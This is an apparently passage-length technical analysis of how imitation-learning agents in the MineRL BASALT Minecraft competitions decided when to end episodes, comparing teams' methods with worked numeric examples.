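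The recordings could do more damage to a policy that recognises caves, because they contain many frames of the situation in which it should end the episode. Suppose, using invented figures, that the other players usually pressed ESC three seconds after entering a cave, and that each of the 67 recordings shows one minute inside a cave. A policy that learned only from the other players would give ESC a probability of one in 60 per frame inside a cave. Including the 67 recordings, which are 1.2% of the FindCave episodes, would lower that probability by about a fifth, to one in 76.

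Even so, a sampling agent would wait only 3.8 seconds inside the cave instead of 3, and a greedy agent would fail to end in either case. This supports Milani and colleagues' view that the odd recordings they found, less than 1% of the dataset, would not affect the outcome of training. They did not test this by training an agent with and without those recordings, and they did not check every recording by hand. They still recommend removing or inspecting the ones they list. Deleting idle frames would in any case remove part of the recording of the player who stared at the waterfall.

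Most of the other recordings without an ending are less of a problem. A player who searches for three minutes and finds no cave is right not to press ESC, and a policy should learn to do the same. Recordings in which the player dies before finishing also give no wrong examples of when to end.

A single bad recording would have mattered more in 2021, when each task had 40 to 80 demonstrations. One recording in which the player forgot to throw the snowball would have been 1.3% to 2.5% of the task's total, at least as large a share as all 67 cave recordings in 2022.

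## Why could a cloned agent not tell that it had finished?

Four obstacles made it hard for cloned BASALT agents to tell when they had finished a task. The agents seldom finished one, a single image did not show what they had already done, the images were small, and the players they copied did not agree on when a task was finished. Nobody appears to have measured how much each obstacle contributed, so the diagnosis rests mostly on what the agents did and could see.

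### Agents that never reached a finished task

The clearest case is the organisers' 2021 baseline agent for MakeWaterfall. In their competition proposal, Shah and colleagues write that it learned to go near waterfalls but did not usually create one, so the waterfalls it approached must have been mostly natural. The agent copied the end of the recordings, where players walk around a waterfall and look at it, but not the earlier step of pouring the water. Shah and colleagues presumed that it approached waterfalls to take pictures and that it usually failed to create one because pouring is a rare action, but they described no test of either idea.

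An agent that has not made a waterfall is right not to end the episode. Training it to recognise a finished waterfall would not help, because it never makes one.

The 2022 agents moved around much better because most teams could start from VPT. But Milani and colleagues found that the agents differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently, so many probably still finished very little. Long building tasks are especially hard to complete without mistakes. A typical house recording contains roughly 180 right-clicks. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each one right and never repaired a mistake, it would build a faultless house in only 16% of its attempts.

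Small mistakes also lead a cloned agent into situations that the recordings do not contain. It trains only on images from human play, but when it plays, its own actions determine what it sees next. After a slightly wrong turn, it may face a view that no player had. Its next choice is then less reliable and may take it even further from what the recordings show. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this mismatch between training and use.

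Ross and Bagnell proved the standard result about it in 2010. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates it for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. If an episode has $H$ steps and the clone picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each, then:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim \min\{H, \varepsilon H^2\}$$

Here $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's expected total reward, $J(\hat{\pi})$ is the clone's, and each step earns at most 1. BASALT has no reward, but we can read the difference as the number of steps the agent spends off track. The square arises because the agent has up to $H$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $H$ later steps.

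An average waterfall recording lasts 1,680 steps. If a clone errs once in 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon H^2$ is about 2,820, which is more than the number of steps in the episode, so the theorem puts no useful limit on the loss. For the theorem to guarantee a loss below a tenth of the steps, the clone would have to err less than once in 16,800 steps.

Ross and Bagnell also showed that this bound cannot be improved for behavioural cloning in general, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). But the bound describes the worst case, in which the agent cannot recover from a mistake. Mistakes in Minecraft are often less serious, because an agent that takes a wrong turn can usually walk back.

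The KAIROS team trained a purely cloned agent to compare with its winning 2021 entry. In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) report that judges found the clone less human-like, although it had learned only from human play. They attribute this to the clone's lack of a hand-written routine that the winning agent used to get out of lakes and past other obstacles.

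In a situation like that, the network still outputs a probability for the end action, but training never corrected it against a recorded frame. If the probability is close to zero, the agent stays in the lake until time runs out. If it is 1% on each frame and the agent samples its actions, the agent has an 87% chance of ending the episode within ten seconds. Distribution shift can therefore make an agent end an episode too early or never end it.

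### The same image after different histories

A policy that sees only the current image has a further problem, which remains even if it has learned the recordings perfectly. Imagine that one particular view of a waterfall appears in 400 recorded frames. In 100 of them the player built the waterfall and ends the episode at that frame. In the other 300 the waterfall is natural and the player walks on. The ideal probability of ending is 100% in the first situation and 0% in the second. The policy receives the same image $o$ in both, so it has to give both the same probability:

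$$P(\text{end} \mid o) = \tfrac{100}{400} \times 1 + \tfrac{300}{400} \times 0 = 25\%$$

This policy gives ending a 25% probability at each step, so an agent that samples its actions from it ends the episode after four steps on average, whether or not it has built anything. An agent that always takes the most probable action never ends the episode if some other action has a probability above 25%. More recordings of the same kind would only make the 25% estimate more precise.

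An agent can also encounter a different mix of situations in play than the recordings contain. The 2021 baseline seldom made a waterfall, so nearly every waterfall it saw was natural. If it had ended the episode on seeing one, it would almost always have been wrong, even though a quarter of the recorded players were right to do so.

In the other building tasks, too, a single image may not show what the agent has already done. From outside, a pen can look the same with or without animals, and an open gate on the far side may be out of view. In BuildVillageHouse, a player who turns full circle for the tour ends up facing the same way as before, so the last image of the tour matches the first. FindCave depends less on history, because an agent can usually see that it is inside a cave. But the rules forbid digging down from the surface, and a single image may not show whether the agent walked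 in or dug its way in.

In *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki call the lack of memory an immediate limitation of their own agents, which also predicted actions from single images. Goecks and colleagues say that most BASALT tasks require memory. The closest thing to evidence from the competition is team obsidian's agent, which used a recurrent network, a type of network with memory, that allowed it to stay by its waterfall and end there.

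In 2021 a team could replace some of this memory with the agent's inventory. The MakeWaterfall agent started with two buckets of water, and pouring one out leaves an empty bucket, so a policy that receives the inventory can distinguish the two situations in the example unless the agent has scooped the water up again. The inventory is less useful for the pen and the house. A falling number of fences shows that the agent has placed some, but not that they form a closed ring or that any animals are inside. The organisers' baseline did not receive the inventory.

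More information can also mislead a cloned policy. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki describe a weapon in the shooter *Doom* that gives off a long blue flash when fired. The flash appears in many frames in which the player is pressing the attack key, so a network can learn to attack whenever it sees the flash, even though the flash is only a result of attacking. The researchers gave their agents no past frames, partly to avoid such false clues.

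The snowball may have had a similar effect in 2021. The hard decision was when to select it. Players who had just selected the snowball were about to throw it, so a policy could predict the throw from the snowball in the player's hand, without learning what a finished pen or house looks like.

### What the agent could see

The 2021 agents received images of 64 by 64 pixels. With Minecraft's usual vertical field of view of 70 degrees, an animal one block tall is about 9 pixels high at 5 blocks away and about 2 pixels high at 20 blocks. To know that the pen task is finished, the agent has to see that the fence encloses two animals of the same kind and none of any other kind.

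KAIROS trained a separate network to recognise useful situations. Goecks and colleagues explain that the network labelled whole images instead of locating objects because the images were so small. A single label covered pigs, horses, cows, sheep and chickens. So even for the winning team's network, the labels did not show whether two animals were the same kind, or how many there were.

The 2022 recordings are 640 by 360 pixels, which makes the animal 20 blocks away about 13 pixels high. An agent benefits from this resolution only if its network receives the image at about that size. Kanervisto and colleagues note that cloned agents commonly use images less than 200 to 300 pixels wide to save computation, and that shrinking an image can make small objects and text disappear. In MakeWaterfall, the empty bucket icon at the bottom of the screen is one such small object.

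Higher resolution did not solve the whole problem. In 2022, GoUp trained a detector for caves and holes on 10,000 labelled images. Its agent searched in places likely to have caves but still struggled to find them, and Milani and colleagues suggest that the detector may have been the bottleneck. A cloned policy has no cave labels and must learn to recognise caves from the keys that players pressed when they were in one.

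### When is a waterfall good enough?

Players had to decide for themselves when a waterfall was beautiful enough, or when a house was close enough to the village's style. The organisers welcomed slight deviations from that style. One player may press the key to end at the first wide view of the waterfall, while another sees the same view and walks on to a better one. The recordings then contain both "end" and "continue" for that view, and both labels are correct.

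The labels that KAIROS collected give a rough idea of how often this happened in 2021. The team's annotators labelled 81,888 images from the recordings, and Goecks and colleagues report the share of images with each label. Each task had at most 80 recordings, so if each ending takes up one frame, at most 80 images per task can show it.

| What the label means | Share of the labels | Images, roughly | Images that can show an ending, at most |
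|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a cave | 1.29% | 1,060 | 8% |
| Good view of a waterfall | 3.16% | 2,590 | 3% |
| Good view of a pen with animals | 4.12% | 3,370 | 2% |
| Good view of a house | 2.58% | 2,110 | 4% |

So in at least 92% of the images in each group, the player carried on. Disagreement between players is only one reason. Some players were still walking to their viewpoint, and the annotators may also have applied the waterfall label to natural waterfalls, since its definition only requires water in view. A policy can use finer details than these labels, but one that recognised only "good view of a waterfall" would give the end action a probability of about 3% there.

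Some of the recorded endings were also poor examples. Goecks and colleagues mention that not all the 2021 demonstrations completed the task. Judges who compared the team's agent with human recordings of MakeWaterfall thought the agent had done the task better 70% of the time. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to players who were not always able or willing to follow the description, and add that players took longer than the agent to choose a spot and to signal the end.

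Disagreement among players about when to stop has a different effect from missing memory. In the natural waterfall example, a policy with memory could replace the 25% chance of stopping with 100% in some cases and 0% in others. But if two players with the same history and view would choose differently, neither memory nor a sharper image can determine when to stop. This does little harm to an agent that samples its actions, because its stopping times would vary about as much as the players' did.

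Players' reaction time is a less likely cause. Players react to what they saw a moment earlier, so Kanervisto and colleagues recommend matching each recorded action with the image from 100 milliseconds before it, which is two frames in BASALT. A waterfall hardly changes in that time, and a player sprinting into a cave covers only about half a block.

### Which obstacle mattered most in each task?

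In FindCave, the main difficulty was probably getting into a cave and recognising it. Shah and colleagues report that even the best agents of 2021 succeeded far less often than people. KAIROS tested a version of its agent that explored at random but had a hand-written rule for throwing the snowball inside a cave. Judges' ratings gave both this version and the clone 24.3 points on the TrueSkill scale, compared with 32.9 for human players. If the clone's main weakness here had been failing to end, the rule should have given the other agent an advantage.

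In MakeWaterfall, the main obstacle, at least for the 2021 baseline, was that the agent failed to pour the water. The clone trained by KAIROS also trailed the team's full agent by the most in this task, scoring 15.2 points against 26.5. Goecks and colleagues do not report how often the clone poured, but one would expect such a gap if it seldom did. For an agent that does pour, the main obstacle is remembering that it has poured while it walks to its viewpoint. Players' differing standards for a good picture are a smaller obstacle.

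CreateVillageAnimalPen has the most precise definition of success, so disagreement about what counts as success matters least there. The agent has to close the fence, lure two matching animals inside and leave without letting them out. Most cloned agents probably failed at one of these steps. An agent that completed them all would mainly have had trouble seeing that it had finished, especially in 2021, because it had to count and compare animals only a few pixels high.

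BuildVillageHouse is the clearest example of agents not reaching the end of a task. Shah and colleagues saw little progress on it in 2021, and all the teams received similar scores. An agent that built a house would also need memory to know that it had given the required tour of it.

### How to tell the causes apart

The missing measurement is the probability that a cloned policy assigns to the end action after the task is complete. Researchers did something similar for the 2019 diamond agent, measuring the probability it assigned to crafting when it had the materials. Doing this for BASALT would require a policy with an output for the end action, and the 2022 baseline probably had none.

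The easiest test is to run the policy on human recordings that it was not trained on, without executing its actions, and record its end probability at every frame. Because a human player made all the decisions, the recordings include finished tasks and the policy cannot drift into unfamiliar situations. If the probability rises steeply in the last second, the policy can recognise a finished task, and its failures in play come from not reaching one. If the probability stays near the base rate, which is one in 1,710 for the waterfall task, the policy has learned almost nothing about when to end.

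In a live version of this test, a person would build a waterfall, walk to a viewpoint and hand the controls to the agent. The same agent would also face a natural waterfall from a similar angle. If it gives the same probability of being finished in both scenes, researchers can retrain it with a memory or with access to its inventory. If the probabilities differ only after retraining, that would show that the original agent couldn't tell the scenes apart because it lacked information about the past.

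Researchers could test perception separately by training the same policy on small and large images, then showing it pens with one cow, with two cows, and with a cow and a sheep. Only the pen with two cows is finished. If the policy can tell the three scenes apart only when it trains on large images, low resolution was the obstacle.

To measure disagreement, several players could watch the same recording and mark when they would have stopped. If their marks were spread evenly over ten seconds, even a perfect copy of the players would give the end action an average probability of only about one in 200 per frame during that time.

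## How did teams that relied on a learned policy get it to end at the right time?

Four of the six teams that placed in the top three in 2021 and 2022 relied mainly on recordings of human play, rather than a hand-written program, to choose their agents' actions. Only obsidian, second in 2021, reported a rule specifically for timing the end action. NotYourRL, voggite and UniTeam used methods that could affect the timing, but the accounts of their work do not describe how their agents ended episodes.

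### A value for ending the episode

Divyansh Garg and Edmund Mills, who competed as Obsidian, had three weeks to prepare, according to *Training Smarter Bots for the Real World* (2022), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Their agent learned by Inverse Q-Learning (IQ-Learn), a method Garg had developed at Stanford.

Unlike behavioural cloning, IQ-Learn takes account of what an action leads to. It trains a network to give each action a number, $Q(s,a)$, for the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, including everything that is likely to follow. The values determine the agent's probabilities:

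$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

Many earlier methods learned a reward that explained the human's choices and, separately, a policy that earned this reward. Training set the two against each other and was often unstable. IQ-Learn needs only $Q$, because the reward follows from it:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, $V$ is the value of a situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. Obsidian trained on the agent's own attempts as well as the human recordings, which should reduce distribution shift.

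No situation follows the end action, so by the usual convention $V(s')$ is zero. The value of ending is therefore only its own reward, while the value of any other action also includes reward from the rest of the episode. This gives the agent a possible reason to end early that a cloned agent lacks. If it is stuck in a lake and has learned low values for carrying on, it becomes more likely to end the episode even though it has not finished the task. Shah and colleagues report obsidian's early endings but give no cause.

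### Remembering the waterfall

The memory in obsidian's policy was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which passes an internal summary from each step to the next. Shah and colleagues credit it with behaviours that similar policies without memory did not learn, including swimming, which takes the same action many steps in a row, and ending the episode beside a new waterfall. They say the latter often made the difference between success and failure in MakeWaterfall.

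But obsidian's agent also received its inventory and the item in its hand as input, so even without memory, the empty bucket could show that it had poured the water. If the policies without memory received the same input, which seems likely, the LSTM must have provided other information, such as how long ago the agent poured the water.

The team trained the LSTM on stretches of consecutive steps, and longer stretches particularly helped in MakeWaterfall. This is probably because training can most easily link the ending to the pouring when both fall within the same stretch. In the invented recording from earlier, 640 frames separate them, so a 100-frame stretch that includes the ending would begin 27 seconds after the player finished pouring. Deleting idle frames, as obsidian did, brings the two events closer together. If 35% of the frames were idle, the gap would shrink to about 415 frames.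 Shah and colleagues do not give the lengths the team tried.

### Allowing the end action only above a threshold

The memory did not stop the agent from ending early, so obsidian let it end the episode only if the probability it assigned to doing so exceeded a threshold. Shah and colleagues do not report the threshold, or say whether it applied to selecting the snowball or to throwing it.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a rule works. Suppose that a policy gives the end action a probability of 0.0006 in ordinary situations, which is close to the base rate for the waterfall task, and 0.2 in front of a finished waterfall. The agent samples its actions and needs 1,000 steps to build the waterfall. The chance that it ends the episode before finishing is:

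$$1 - (1 - 0.0006)^{1000} \approx 0.45$$

If the team changes every end probability below 0.05 to zero, the agent can no longer end the episode during the 1,000 ordinary steps. In front of the finished waterfall, it still has a 0.2 probability of ending the episode at each step. This takes five steps on average, or a quarter of a second, and the agent has a 99% chance of ending within one second.

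Any threshold between 0.0006 and 0.2 would work equally well here, but the choice gets harder if some unfinished scenes look finished. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 steps show a natural waterfall, and the policy gives the end action a probability of 0.06 at each.

| Rule | Episodes that end before the waterfall is finished | Average time to end after finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling without a threshold | 60% | 5 steps |
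| Threshold of 0.05 | 27% | 5 steps |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 0% | 5 steps |
| Threshold of 0.3 | 0% | Never ends |

The figures in the table apply to an agent that still draws its action at random once the end probability is above the threshold. If the program instead ended the episode as soon as the probability crossed the threshold, a threshold of 0.05 would end every episode at the first natural waterfall.

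The policy never gives the end action a probability above 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.3 the agent misses the ending every time it finishes a waterfall. Such low probabilities don't necessarily mean the policy is flawed. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by members of UniTeam, estimates that a cave comes into view around the last two seconds of a successful FindCave recording. Only one of those roughly 40 frames contains ESC, so a policy that could not tell them apart should give ESC a probability of only 2.5% and would never end the episode even with a threshold of 0.05.

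The right threshold depends on how long players linger before they end the episode. Deleting idle frames shortens that time in the training data, so obsidian's two measures complement each other.

The rule also suggests that obsidian's agent sampled its actions. A greedy agent would choose the end action only when it was already more probable than every other action, so the team would have had little need for a modest threshold.

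A threshold can only block endings, so it cannot help an agent that ends too rarely. It also doesn't check whether the agent did the task correctly. Stanford HAI reports that Garg and Mills's agent once stacked fences into a skyscraper and once caged a villager instead of an animal. If the policy had given the end action a high probability beside the caged villager, the threshold would have allowed the episode to end.

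### Rewarding the later part of an episode

NotYourRL, which placed third in 2021, planned to train its agent with a learned reward. The usual method is to show people pairs of short clips, ask which is better, and train a network to predict their answers. The team ran short of time, so it labelled the pairs automatically. It ranked clips of human play above clips of the agent, and clips of the agent above clips of random play. It also ranked clips from later in an episode above earlier ones, assuming that most of the reward comes towards the end.

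This last rule could in principle have taught the agent to value a finished task, since a waterfall or a closed pen appears mostly in later clips. But it could not have taught the agent when to stop. In the standard version of the method, the predicted chance that clip A beats clip B is:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards the network predicts for the steps in each clip. If the clips are equally long, adding 1 to the reward of every step changes both totals by the same amount and leaves every prediction unchanged. But if an agent can end its episode, the shift can change when it should do so. If each step in front of a waterfall earns a reward of 1 and the agent discounts the future by 1% per step, continuing indefinitely is worth 100. Unless the end action itself earns more than that, the agent does best to stand there until time runs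 out. If each step instead earns −1, the agent does best to end the episode immediately, whether or not it is in front of a waterfall.

The learned reward did not work well enough for this to matter. Shah and colleagues report that the network picked the preferred clip with over 80% accuracy in all four tasks, but the reward did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. They suggest that the better and worse clips were easy to tell apart without revealing much about the task.

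An example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen. If two thirds of the pairs set human play against the agent or the agent against random play, and the network got 95% of these right and guessed on the remaining third, the earlier-or-later pairs, it would reach 80% accuracy without having learned anything about completion. Shah and colleagues do not report accuracy by type of pair.

NotYourRL dropped the reward and submitted the network it had trained by imitation alone. That network gave each action a value, and agents of this type usually take the action with the highest value. If NotYourRL's agent did so, it was more likely to miss the end of a task than to end early, but there is no report of either.

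### Giving rare actions more weight

Voggite, which placed third in 2022, set out to improve the behavioural cloning baseline. Its small policy trained quickly, so the team had time to try variations. In one, they weighted each action according to how often it occurred, so that training would focus on rare but important actions.

If training counts every ending $w$ times, the ideal policy multiplies its odds of ending by $w$ in every situation. With a weight of 40, the probability of ending in front of the finished waterfall rises from 20% to 91%, so the agent ends almost immediately. But the probability in ordinary situations also rises, from 0.06% to 2.3%, so an agent that samples its actions would end after 43 steps on average, about two seconds into its climb.

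Adding a threshold would prevent that. A threshold of 0.82 after reweighting blocks the same steps as a threshold of 0.1 without reweighting. Reweighting therefore doesn't help an ideal policy tell a finished task from an unfinished one, though it does shorten the wait at the end. A real network might gain more, because errors on rare frames would affect its training more.

The size of the weight matters. A simple scheme divides by frequency, so an action like ESC that occurs in one frame out of 1,710 gets a weight of 1,710. If a player pressed "use" in 30 of a recording's 1,680 frames, that action would get a weight of 56. ESC would then get about 30 times as much weight as the action that pours the water, although pouring was the step that the 2021 baseline usually left out. A team that wanted its agent to pour more often could easily end up with one that stopped too soon. Milani and colleagues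 do not give voggite's weights or report whether its policy had an ESC output.

### Letting one action change the next

The team also noticed that some actions mark the start of a new phase. In MakeWaterfall, the agent should climb down and look for a viewpoint after it pours the water. Voggite listed these "trigger actions" by hand and specified how each should change the probabilities of later actions. For example, once the agent starts building, it becomes less likely to walk forward.

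Milani and colleagues do not say that a trigger changed the probability of ESC, but a hypothetical example shows what such a trigger could do. In this example, the agent uses the blind policy for the waterfall task, which gives ESC a probability of one in 1,710 in every frame, and completes the invented recording's steps at the player's pace. The trigger sets that probability to zero until the agent has poured the water.

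| When the episode ends | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent has poured the water | 45% | 0% |
| After pouring, before reaching the viewpoint | 17% | 31% |
| After reaching the viewpoint | 35% | 63% |
| Never, until time runs out | 3% | 6% |

The trigger almost doubles the share of episodes that end after the agent has reached the viewpoint, even though the policy still can't recognise anything. It lets the agent remember only that it has poured the water. It contains no information about the viewpoint, so nearly a third of the episodes still end too early. If the trigger also made ESC ten times as likely after the pouring, 98% of the episodes would end before the agent reached its viewpoint.

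A trigger fires when the agent takes an action, even if the action fails. If the agent presses "use" with a bucket while facing open air, it pours nothing, but the program would still move on to the next phase. The method also needs an action that clearly marks progress. Pouring water does this in MakeWaterfall, and closing a gate might in the pen task, but FindCave has no such action because the agent only has to walk into a cave.

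### Copying the ending from a recording

UniTeam's agent, second in 2022, searched recordings of human play for the situation most like its own and copied the players' actions from there. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2022) describes how, at every step, the agent added up the differences between the components of its own VPT embedding and those of the recording it was following. If this distance rose above about 0.35, the agent searched for a new match before the usual 128 steps were over. These early searches typically reduced the distance from 0.37 to between 0.16 and 0.18.

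The paper does not mention ESC or any safeguard against false endings. In their 2023 follow-up, Malato and colleagues write that the search could use a single recorded end action in the right circumstances, but they do not report that the competition agent did this.

If it did, a poor match could end the episode early. Suppose the search picked a random frame from waterfall recordings of 1,680 frames each, and the agent followed each match for 128 steps. Then 128 of the 1,680 possible starting points, or 7.6%, would lead to the ESC press at the end of the recording. The agent would press ESC once every 1,680 steps on average, almost the same rate as a blind policy under sampling.

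A good search does much better than this, but it can still confuse a natural waterfall with one the agent built. Malato and colleagues found that VPT's embeddings depend heavily on how a scene looks, although they believe past frames also matter. VPT processes the images in four successive blocks, each with a memory of the last 128 steps. Even if every block passes on information from the one before, the embedding can reach back at most 512 steps, or about 26 seconds. In the invented recording, 32 seconds pass between the pouring and the ending, so the embedding at the end cannot reach back to the pouring.

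The distance limit offers some protection, because the agent abandons a recording when its current scene drifts too far from the recorded one. But the paper describes the same limit for every action, including ESC, which ends the episode. A stricter limit for ESC, such as 0.15, would serve the same purpose as obsidian's confidence threshold.

### UniTeam's later tests without ESC

Members of the team disabled ESC for all agents when they tested the method again in FindCave. They argued in 2023 that the end action makes up a tiny part of the training data, so a cloned agent would probably ignore it or use it incorrectly. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) repeats the argument, but neither paper describes a test of it. The cloned agents in these comparisons were fine-tuned VPT models, which have no output for ESC unless somebody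 adds one, and that might be a simpler reason for them to ignore the key.

The researchers counted an episode as a success if the agent spent more than five seconds in a cave, rather than using ESC as the signal. In the 2024 paper, the search agent succeeded in 43% of 60 episodes, and three cloned agents based on VPT models of different sizes succeeded in 24% to 33%. By this measure, the cloned agents sometimes reached a point where ending the episode would have been correct, but it is unknown how often they would have pressed ESC there.

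Malato and colleagues argue that the five-second rule is as robust as an end action, since an agent that works as intended will stay in the cave once it has entered. But the rule does not require the agent to recognise that it has finished. In one of their successful episodes, the search agent entered a cave after about 15 seconds, wandered around inside and died after 30.

To measure time spent in a cave, the researchers trained a classifier on single images. They labeled the thirtieth frame from the end of each FindCave recording as a cave and a random frame from the first half as no cave, then corrected the labels partly by hand. This gave them about 5,450 images of each kind. The classifier's training data was therefore balanced, whereas a policy trained on the same recordings has only one ending in about 1,290 frames to learn from.

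The classifier was 97.9% accurate on images it had not trained on, but a single image would still not be enough evidence to end an episode. If errors were independent and equally common for images with and without caves, the classifier would falsely detect a cave about once every 47 frames, or every 2.4 seconds. The five-second rule avoids this by requiring 100 cave images in a row. The researchers used the classifier only to score the agents, but a team could have used one to decide when to press ESC.

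### Which error does each method risk?

| Method | What it needs | Error it risks | Reported effect on endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (obsidian) | Training stretches long enough to connect the finished work with the ending | Either, if the memory does not reach back far enough | The agent stayed by its waterfall and ended there |
| Confidence threshold (obsidian) | A higher end probability after completion than before it | Missed endings, if the threshold is too high | The team used it to reduce early endings; no rates |
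| Preferring later clips (NotYourRL) | A separate reward for ending | Either, depending on the reward for continuing | No visible improvement in behaviour; the team dropped the reward |
| Reweighting (voggite) | The frequency of each action | Premature endings | No report |
| Trigger actions (voggite) | An action that marks progress | Premature endings, if the action failed | No report |
| Copying from recordings (UniTeam) | Recordings that keep the ESC press, and a close match | Premature endings after a false match; missed endings if the team removed ESC | No report |

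The threshold is the easiest of these methods to add. It requires no retraining and works with any policy that assigns a probability to the end action, so voggite could have used one to limit the side effects of reweighting. A team could choose the threshold by running the policy on recordings held out of training and comparing the end probability at the players' endings with the probability everywhere else. In 2021 there were only 40 to 80 recordings per task, so holding out ten would have provided only ten endings to compare.

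With so few examples, setting the threshold somewhat too high would usually have made sense in the pen and house tasks, where a late ending usually does little harm. Ending late is riskier in FindCave, because an agent that waits too long can walk back out of the cave or die in it.

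## How did teams detect completion and force the ending with hand-written rules?

The winning teams of both years, KAIROS in 2021 and GoUp in 2022, left most decisions to a hand-written program. Each team used a cloned policy to move the agent around, trained separate networks to recognise important scenes, and wrote a state machine to choose the next subtask.

A hand-written program can end an episode when a detector reports that the task is done, or when it reaches its last instruction. KAIROS relied on a detector in FindCave. In the waterfall and house tasks, its program ran to the last step and threw the snowball whether or not the earlier steps had worked. The evidence on the pen task is mixed.

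### What KAIROS's program had to work with

To know what the agent was looking at, the program used the classifier that KAIROS had trained on its 81,888 labelled images. The team used 13 labels. One of them, "none", marked images with nothing relevant in view and made up 54.47% of the total. Goecks and colleagues also list the steps the program followed in each task, and these show what the other labels were for:

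| Label | What the image shows | Share | Use in the listed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside_cave | The agent is inside a cave | 1.29% | Triggers the snowball in FindCave |
| at_the_top | The agent is on a mountain top, looking at a cliff | 3.97% | Starts the building of the waterfall |
| has_open_space | Flat ground of about 6 by 6 blocks | 7.33% | Starts the building of the pen or house |
| has_animals | At least one farm animal | 9.38% | Marks places on the map where the agent can look for animals |
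| animals_inside_pen | The agent is in the pen with all the animals it lured | 0.81% | Possibly lets the agent leave the pen |
| good_waterfall_view, good_pen_view, good_house_view | Water, a pen with animals, or a house in view | 3.16%, 4.12%, 2.58% | None |

The three "good view" labels nearly describe what should be on the screen when the agent ends a waterfall, pen or house episode, but none of the listed steps waits for one of them.

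A cave detector has more relevant examples to learn from than a cloned policy does, because far more of the recorded images show the inside of a cave than a snowball throw. The label also directly marks that the agent is in a cave, while the timing of a throw depends on when the player felt like stopping.

Rare labels are still a problem, because a classifier that never answered "inside a cave" would be right about 98.7% of the images. KAIROS therefore sampled rare labels more often during training. Goecks and colleagues give the probability of sampling label $i$ as:

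$$P(x_i) = 1 - \frac{N_i}{M}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of times the label occurs and $M$ is the total number of labels. This gives 0.987 for "inside a cave" and 0.455 for "none". The 13 values add up to about 12, so they must be relative weights. If training picked a label according to these weights and then an image with that label, the share of "inside a cave" images rose from 1.3% to about 8%, and the share of "none" fell from 54% to under 4%.

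This makes the classifier less likely to overlook a cave, but it also inflates its confidence. Suppose a certain kind of dark, unclear image shows the inside of a cave once for every 90 times it shows nothing relevant. After this sampling, the classifier would treat the two as about equally likely, so a confidence of 50% would be a poor reason to end an episode.

The program also needed to know where the agent was, but the competition rules didn't let it read the agent's coordinates. KAIROS estimated the position from the agent's actions. A Minecraft player walks 4.317 metres a second, so each frame of walking moved the agent 0.216 metres on the program's map. Each frame of sprinting moved it 0.281 metres, and each frame of sprinting with jumps moved it 0.356. The program added up the camera turns to get the direction, and marked on the map where the classifier had detected animals, water,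 caves or open ground.

The estimate goes wrong when the agent walks into an obstacle, because the map keeps moving while the agent stands still. Goecks and colleagues could not reliably detect this. Five seconds of pushing against a fence would shift the map by about 22 metres, enough for the agent to miss its pen on the way back.

The throw was easy to script because the designers knew what the agent carried at the start of each task and could write the snowball's inventory position into the program. Slides by Sirine Younsi, a master's student, about the paper by Goecks and colleagues show that the code selected the snowball from position 8 or 22.

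### What made the program throw the snowball?

| Task | What the agent did first | What came directly before the throw |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Searched for a cave | The classifier detected that the agent was inside one |
| MakeWaterfall | Climbed until the classifier detected a mountain top, stacked blocks for extra height, looked down and poured the water | The agent walked away and turned around |
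| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Found open ground, built the pen, went to the nearest animals on the map, held out food and led them back | The agent moved away from the pen and turned around |
| BuildVillageHouse | Found open ground and built the house | The agent moved away and turned around |

In MakeWaterfall, the classifier helped choose the location, but none of the listed steps checks for a waterfall. This was a modest risk because water poured from a high ledge falls on its own, and an agent that then walks away and turns around will usually have the waterfall in view. But if the classifier mistook a small hill for a mountain top, the agent would build a poor waterfall there and still end the episode.

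Building the house depended more on luck, because the program repeated a human player's actions from one of the recordings without adapting them to the new site. If the ground is one block higher than it was in the recording, a wall block may land in the wrong place or not at all, and the program carries on with the next action. At the end, it throws the snowball in front of whatever it has built. Goecks and colleagues write in their main text that the agent tours the house, but in their list of steps it only moves away and turns around. From one spot outside, a viewer can see at most two walls of a simple house.

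For the pen, the program probably checked for animals at least once. In the main text, the agent "attempts to lure" animals to the pen and then throws the snowball, which sounds like a script that runs to its end whether or not the luring works. But in the list of steps, the agent leaves only "once inside the pen together with the animals". The label animals_inside_pen describes this situation and has no other obvious use. Younsi's flowchart of the task also includes the condition that an animal is inside the pen.

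But that check came before the agent left the pen. Animals follow a player who holds their food, so they could walk out behind the agent. The listed steps don't include closing the gate or checking the pen again before the throw. So even with the check, the ending was scripted.

The animals may not have followed the agent at all. In Minecraft, pigs follow carrots, cows and sheep follow wheat, and chickens follow seeds. The classifier had one label for all of them, so the program could not use its output to choose which food to hold out. Goecks and colleagues do not explain how the agent chose.

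Suppose, as an invented example, that the program builds a closed pen in 80% of episodes, that two matching animals follow the agent inside in half of those, and that the agent gets out without losing them in 80% of the cases where they follow. It then completes the task in 32% of episodes. Without a final check, a script that always runs to its end would still throw the snowball every time, so the other 68% of episodes would end prematurely.

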